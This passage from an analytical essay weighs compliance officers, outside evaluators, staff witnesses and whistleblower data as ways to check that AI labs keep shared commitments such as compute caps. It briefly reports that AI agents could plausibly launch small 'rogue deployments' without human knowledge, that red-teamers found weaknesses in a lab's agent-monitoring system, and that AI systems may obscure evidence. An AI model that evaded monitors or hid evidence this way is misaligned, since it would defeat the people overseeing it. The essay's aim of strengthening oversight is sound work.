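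A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it has not published. But an employee who talks to an evaluator next month doesn't know which disclosures could get her dismissed. She may decide to answer only what she is asked, and if the evaluator asks about one approved model, he won't learn about an unregistered folder.

California's SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who spoke only to the evaluator, because the law does not list evaluators as recipients. A lab could fill the gap with a written rule that it will not discipline an employee for anything she says in an authorised interview, unless she knowingly lies. The lab should give her the rule before the interview, and the rule should list the few subjects she must leave out, such as passwords or the details of model architecture. OpenAI could still punish someone who secretly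 sent documents to a third party.

### How pressure reaches evaluators

An outside evaluator has no salary or shares that the lab can take away, but it still depends on the lab for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access has a downside. METR has described this downside in its own work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement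 on some of METR's earlier agreements.

METR also acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the release of its private information. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

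Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary caution. The option for labs to leave is more worrying, because it could distort the overall results even if every published sentence were true. Suppose ten labs join such an exercise and four have a serious problem. If two of those four leave quietly, the report will cover eight labs, two of them with the problem, and readers will see a rate of 25% instead of 40%. When labs have made a shared commitment, the one that leaves may be the one its rival wanted to hear about. METR's reluctance to compare companies would also be a handicap in that case, since each lab needs to know whether the other has kept the commitment.

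The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows similar pressures at a single company. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said its feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected what they wrote and which redactions they accepted. Their time on site was also limited. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers worked there for six days in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

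Still, METR does publish findings that labs would rather not read. On May 8, 2026, eleven days before it released the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other objections, METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the broadest access of any evaluator, so a lab may tolerate considerable criticism. But in that review METR was objecting to an argument, and it has not yet published a finding that a host lab secretly broke a promise to a competitor. Its willingness to criticise a survey is only weak evidence of what it would do if it discovered such a breach.

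The simplest protection would be for each lab that joins a shared commitment to agree that the other parties will hear within days if it ends an evaluation early or refuses to renew one. The evaluator's contract should also run for a fixed period, so that management cannot cut it short after seeing a draft.

### Dividing the work with an internal officer

An officer's main advantage over outside evaluators is that she stays. Apollo's team will put in roughly 500 working days over four months (6 people × about 85 days each), enough for about five audits of the size Gomez and colleagues propose. But a project leader who knew the end date could wait until the evaluators left. If the officer still has her access, she can check what happens after that.

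A compliance officer with access to every compartment also knows where records are kept. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had noticed gaps. OpenAI may not have known what was missing. She could have given the evaluators the complete set on the first day, or told them why she couldn't.

Outside evaluators are more independent than compliance officers and freer to publish. They return to another employer when the project ends, and their reputation depends partly on finding problems. An officer's report may go no further than a committee of directors, but METR can publish its findings at Anthropic and dispute a redaction in public, which makes it harder for directors to ignore an awkward report.

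A lab could combine these strengths if it let the evaluators check the officer rather than repeat all her work:

1. The officer gives the evaluators her register of compartments and her log of refusals, with code names disguised where necessary.
2. The evaluators choose a random fifth of her inspections and repeat them, like the engineers who rechecked the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.
3. They also run the seeded tests, since an outsider is less likely to warn her.
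4. Where the evaluators may not see a record, the officer extracts the one fact they need. In the compute case, she could give them the total number of operations without the number of parameters.
5. The officer certifies compliance to the rival lab, and the evaluators publish what they checked and whether they agree with her.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the evaluators have to take the compliance officer's word for some figures. They could ask a second officer to extract those figures separately, or look at a random sample of the original records in a sealed room at the lab.

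Under OpenAI's rule on employee statements, the company currently decides whether to attest to something Apollo has heard. The officer could make that decision instead. She could open the relevant compartment, confirm or correct the statement, and sign the attestation herself. Management could object to releasing a trade secret but could not prevent her from confirming that a run took place. At a lab with no separate officer, the internal team that the White House accord requires could do this if its members had the same access.

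Two labs might share an evaluator. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could tell each lab whether the other had kept a shared commitment, without passing on anything else. Labs would worry about leaks, and they have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR's own compartments might help. It sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts some of it to particular people inside the organisation (METR, 2026). A separate team could work at each lab and pass only its conclusions to a small group at METR. But the two teams might interpret the cap differently if they could not talk to each other, so the labs would still have to agree beforehand on one method of counting.

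METR would also become a more attractive target for thieves. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. It would be safer to keep detailed evidence on each lab's own machines, as OpenAI requires of Apollo, and let only the signed conclusion leave the lab.

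## Whether a few witnesses can replace many

A lab with five compliance officers and six outside evaluators has eleven people checking whether it keeps its promises. If work were broadly visible inside the lab, several hundred employees might see enough to notice a breach without being asked to look. The eleven can replace them only if each is much more likely than an ordinary employee to find a breach, and if no single event is likely to stop all eleven.

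### What a small group does better

In the invented compute case, doubling the staff of the cluster, finance and research teams would not expose the breach, because the new employees would see the same partial records as their colleagues. One officer who can read all three sets of records can add up the total.

Looking for problems is also part of an officer's job. An engineer who notices an odd log entry has her own work to finish and may assume that somebody else has already asked about it. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. Most employees never get three weeks just to look for weaknesses.

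A small group also keeps secrets better. If each person has a 1% chance of being compromised per year, the invented rate used earlier for officers, the chance of at least one compromise in a given year is about 5% for five people and 87% for 200.

A few people can also vouch for evidence that a lab will never publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for inviting evaluators in, and lists compute and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive. A rival would need that information to check that the lab is keeping to a compute cap.

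The drawback of relying on a few witnesses is that outsiders have to trust their judgment as well as their honesty. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Counting the operations in a training run leaves less room for interpretation, so a rival could more safely rely on a few people for that.

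### What a large group does better

Executives know who their five compliance officers are and can try to silence each of them by dismissal, promotion or charm. They can't do this to 200 employees, especially if they don't know who has noticed anything.

Ordinary staff also notice things that nobody thought to check. A technician may wonder why a supposedly idle hall is drawing so much power, or a researcher may hear a colleague describe results that no registered model could have produced. Neither observation would appear in the records an officer checks, such as job logs, invoices and approvals.

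Broad visibility may be most valuable for the breaches it prevents. If a forbidden run needs 60 people, its leader has to persuade or deceive all of them, then worry for years about who might change jobs or fall out with a manager. Officers deter breaches too, but a plotter who learns which compartments they visit and how they work can plan around them, which he can't do with a colleague whose suspicions he doesn't know about.

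### A simple model of detection

How many employees is an officer worth? The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at an AI lab.

Suppose *n* employees could each recognise a breach, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 98% for 200 employees and about 10% for five.

A compliance officer is more likely than an ordinary employee to expose a breach because she has access to every compartment and looks for breaches on purpose. Suppose each officer has an independent 40% chance of finding and reporting the breach when the office is working properly. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats all the officers at once, such as executives capturing the office or shutting it out of the compartment that matters. The chance that at least one of *k* officers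 exposes the breach is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ). This is 28% for one officer, 55% for three and just under the 70% ceiling for ten.

Three officers therefore match about 40 employees who could recognise the breach, and no number of officers could match 60.

| Number of officers | 30% chance of common-cause failure | 20% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| 3 | 55% | 63% | 71% |
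| 5 | 65% | 74% | 83% |
| 10 | 70% | 80% | 89% |

A lab with one officer should first hire two more, which adds 27 percentage points. After that, making the office harder to capture or shut out helps more than hiring more officers. Going from three officers to ten adds 15 points, while keeping three and cutting the chance of common-cause failure from 30% to 10% adds 16 without giving anyone else access to the lab's secrets. Cash-only pay and separate reporting lines are probably also cheaper than seven more salaries.

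Employees can also all fail to report for the same reason. One well-publicised dismissal might frighten all 200, or they might all hold shares that would fall if the breach came out. If the same 30% chance of common-cause failure applies to them, the chance that at least one reports falls from 98% to 69%, and it takes about 76 employees rather than 40 to match three officers. People in a large group can also be less likely to act because each expects someone else to speak up. If this cut each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of any report from 200 people would be 63%.

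The most important input is *n*, the number of potential witnesses, which depends little on the size of the company. In the compute case, nobody on the three teams could recognise the breach from their own records, so *n* is zero, or perhaps one if an executive planned it. A lab with 5,000 employees and strict compartments may have fewer potential witnesses than one with 50 employees who can all read the logs.

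### Who exposes fraud in practice

There are no statistics on who exposes broken promises between AI labs, but there are some on who exposes fraud. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about the largest case each has recently investigated. The latest report, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for.

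Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Only 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), or somewhat more if some of the anonymous tips also came from staff. Many of the other tips came from customers and suppliers, and a lab's customers would be unlikely to notice a secret training run. Employees' tips still exposed considerably more frauds than internal audit did, but auditors are a tiny fraction of most companies' staff, so each auditor was probably far more likely to expose a fraud than an ordinary colleague was.

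Frauds found through tips had typically lasted 12 months, as had those found by internal audit. A forbidden training run could be over by then. Frauds found by automated monitoring or surveillance had typically lasted six or seven months.

Most of ACFE's cases are fairly small thefts from an employer, with a median loss of $104,000, and the employer usually wants to catch the thief. A lab that breaks a shared commitment is more like a company that misleads its investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds of that kind at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first exposed it. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

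They then set aside the cases that came out through the company's own management and board. In the remaining 152, six groups were each responsible for at least 10% of the exposures, and the SEC came next:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
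| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Employees account for the largest share, but 17% is modest for the people best placed to know. The consequences of speaking up may explain some of this. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. A lab could not count on short sellers, analysts and journalists to make up the difference, because they often work from public information, and there would be little of it about a secret training run.

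Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and this applies to much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample but only 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries.

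A clear duty to look also seems to help. After the Enron scandal, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Auditors exposed only about 16 cases over the whole period, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The study found no sign that the new legal protection for employee whistleblowers had any effect. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), reports that the share of cases discovered by people with an explicit mandate to detect fraud also rose, from 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to slightly more than half afterwards.

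This is encouraging for designated witnesses, but the auditors often lost clients for reporting fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or soon after, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud.

### The frauds nobody found

All these figures leave out frauds that never come to light and frauds that end so early that the public never hears of them. An officer who found and stopped a forbidden run in its first week would not appear in a study of scandals, so such studies probably understate what internal watchers achieve. ACFE's survey includes many frauds that companies dealt with privately, but only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

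*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients suddenly came under scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and investors. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before this scrutiny came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

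Suppose frauds surfaced at 1% of the other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients. If the two groups had been equally dishonest beforehand, ordinary scrutiny found at most a third of the frauds, since even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients could have missed some. The actual estimate was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than others, for which the researchers cite several earlier studies. It also ranges from 29% to 52% across definitions of misconduct.

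A company of that size usually has thousands of employees. If 200 of them could recognise a fraud, and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, 98% of frauds would come to light without help from anyone else. With the same 2% chance, only about 20 such employees would give a detection rate of one third. Either very few people can usually recognise a fraud, or those who can are much less likely to report it than the 2% figure implies. In both cases, a large staff is less likely to expose a fraud than its size suggests, even at companies without strict compartments.

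The missing cases can also distort a comparison between methods. Suppose labs break 1,000 promises. In 900 cases the lab relies on its staff, who expose 20% of the breaches. In the other 100 it has a good compliance office, which exposes 60%. Staff therefore expose 180 breaches and officers expose 60. Someone who saw only the exposed cases would credit staff with three quarters of them, even though officers were three times as likely to expose a breach. This problem affects ACFE's comparison less, because 80% of the organisations in its survey had an internal audit department.

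The fraud data therefore can't supply a value for the 2% or the 40% in the model, but they make it hard to believe that either ordinary employees or official watchers catch nearly everything.

### Can six people cover a frontier lab?

A small group may have too much to read. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in October 2026. He said large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants the number of evaluators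 to grow with the models' capability. John Strand, who owns another security firm, told the same magazine the arrangement was the best news he had seen all week.

Krell is right about the volume. If each of 5,000 employees produced one important document a week, six evaluators each reading 40 documents a day would read only 1,200 of them, or 24%, in a five-day week. They would have no time left to interview anyone or run a test.

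METR still published three documents within three weeks of October 15, when Anthropic announced METR's access. Its first review of the August Risk Report came out on October 20. Its second came out on November 5, along with an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had probably begun some of this work earlier. It also knew the subject of each document in advance, which made the work much easier than searching a company for a breach that may not exist.

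That search is much smaller if the lab's commitment is narrow, such as a cap of 10²⁷ operations on each training run. If the lab's owned and rented machines can perform 10²⁸ operations in a quarter, at most nine runs could exceed the cap in that time. To catch runs that someone had split up, officers could check every job larger than 1% of the cap, of which there could be no more than 1,000. Five officers with 50 working days each would have to check about four jobs a day apiece, mostly to find out which model each job had trained. To stay below that threshold, someone would have to split a forbidden run into more than 100 pieces. The officers would also need the invoices to be sure they knew about every machine.

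By this reasoning, six people could check a compute cap but not a promise to "maintain adequate safeguards", which might be broken in any of thousands of documents. The size of the office should depend more on what the lab has committed to than on how capable its models are. Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, so the number of evaluators may grow. But a biosecurity team and a team that studies misaligned models look for different problems, so having both does not give a lab two chances of catching the same breach.

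AI could read what the officers cannot, as Anthropic plans for its development logs. This introduces another common-cause failure, because if five officers rely on one AI system to choose what they read, they will all miss whatever it misses. Anthropic warns that future AI systems may be good at obscuring evidence, and it recommends very high standards of proof when such systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Officers should therefore choose part of their reading at random, without help from the AI.

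### Officers who work from tips

An employee may see something strange without knowing whether it matters, while an officer who could understand it doesn't know where to look. In the compute case, a member of the finance team could not have recognised a breach, but she might have thought it odd that a research team wanted a second chip supplier so urgently. A lab should therefore ask its staff to report what puzzles them as well as what they believe is a violation.

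Suppose 20 employees each see something odd and each have a 5% chance of mentioning it. The chance of at least one tip is then 64%. If a tip raises an officer's chance of finding the breach from 40% to 80%, a single officer's overall chance rises from 28% to 46%. Hiring a second officer would help about as much, but tips don't require giving anyone access to more secrets.

Employees' tips help more when they can bypass the compliance office. Suppose there are three officers and 40 employees who could recognise the breach. If the employees can report only to the compliance office, and a captured office ignores them, the chance of exposure is 63%. If they can also report to someone the office does not control, such as a director or an outside evaluator, it is 80%, which is above the ceiling for any number of officers working alone. This assumes that whatever captures the office doesn't also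 silence the employees.

Anthropic already has part of this design. UA.News reports that it encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI. METR can then use its own access to follow up. Fewer tips are likely to get through at OpenAI, which selects the employees who may start a conversation with Apollo.

Many whistleblowers do not use an official channel. In ACFE's survey, 32% of those who went directly to a person instead told their immediate supervisor first. At a lab with compartments, that supervisor may be leading the project concerned. A written rule could require supervisors to pass such reports to both the office and an outside recipient within a day or two.

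A lab can also pay for tips, which only 14% of the organisations in the survey did. If a reward raised each employee's chance of reporting a breach from 2% to 6%, 13 employees would be as likely to produce a report as 40 without the reward. This would suit a lab with small compartments, because it doesn't require more witnesses. The 2007 version of the whistleblower study found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had not increased frivolous suits, which eases the worry that rewards would attract many weak accusations. A lab would have to fund its rewards in advance, since a breach usually produces no recovered money to share.

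### A wider circle of readers

Another mixed design lets only a few officers see the raw records but lets many employees read the conclusions. Anthropic, for example, gives at least 200 employees its full Risk Reports. Readers who know one part of the company well may spot a false statement about it.

However, general permission to object may not achieve much. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR found problems with the sample size and wording of a staff survey that the report relied on. Careful readers inside the company could also have noticed these problems, and some may well have. But Anthropic does not promise to publish the internal feedback on its reports, so an outsider can't tell whether the readers missed the problems or the company overruled them.

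The design would work better if certifications made specific claims that readers could contradict. Suppose the officer in the compute case has seen only the cluster's logs and drafts a certification for the rival lab. If she writes that no model exceeded the cap, nobody on the three teams has any reason to object. But if she writes that the largest run used 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a single stage, every researcher on the project will know there were two. She should show each draft to people from every compartment it covers and ask each of them if they know anything that would make it false. The rival could receive a shorter version.

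A signed answer to a direct question is also more informative than silence. An employee who keeps quiet about a Risk Report may not have read it, but one who signs "no" has either seen nothing wrong or lied, and most people find it easier to say nothing than to lie in writing. But the draft spreads information between compartments, so it should contain only the few facts that the officer's conclusion depends on.

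### Employees chosen by lot

A lab could also lend the compliance office some ordinary employees. Every quarter, an outside body might pick ten at random to each spend two weeks inside three compartments, working beside an officer. Plotters would not know who was coming, and the visitors would have little time to become loyal to the project. No large AI lab appears to have tried this.

Companies have long used a related measure against fraud, moving staff between jobs or making them take holidays so that somebody else does their work and may notice problems. Only 27% of the organisations in the fraud survey did this, but they had lower median losses and found frauds sooner. Refusing to take holidays is also among the warning signs that ACFE links to the largest losses, with a median of $250,000. These are only correlations, and a company that rotates its staff is probably careful in other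 ways.

If ten visitors each see three of 45 compartments at random every quarter, a given compartment has about a 50% chance of a visit in any quarter and a 94% chance over a year. If no two visitors saw the same compartment, they would cover 30 each quarter. An officer would have to accompany the visitors and compare their observations, because someone who sees three compartments could easily miss a breach that extends into a fourth.

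The visitors would be more exposed to retaliation than the officers. A junior engineer who reports a problem goes back to her old team two weeks later, and her manager still decides her pay. The office should therefore report what the ten visitors found as a group, without saying who noticed what. The lab will also want to excuse people who are busy or whom it considers a security risk. If it can excuse anyone it likes, it will in effect choose the visitors, so the outside body should record every excuse and draw the replacement itself.

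Ten visitors a quarter also adds up to 200 people in five years, each of whom has seen inside three compartments meant to be closed to them. A lab could slow this growth by choosing some visitors who have already served, but plotters would then have fewer colleagues to worry about.
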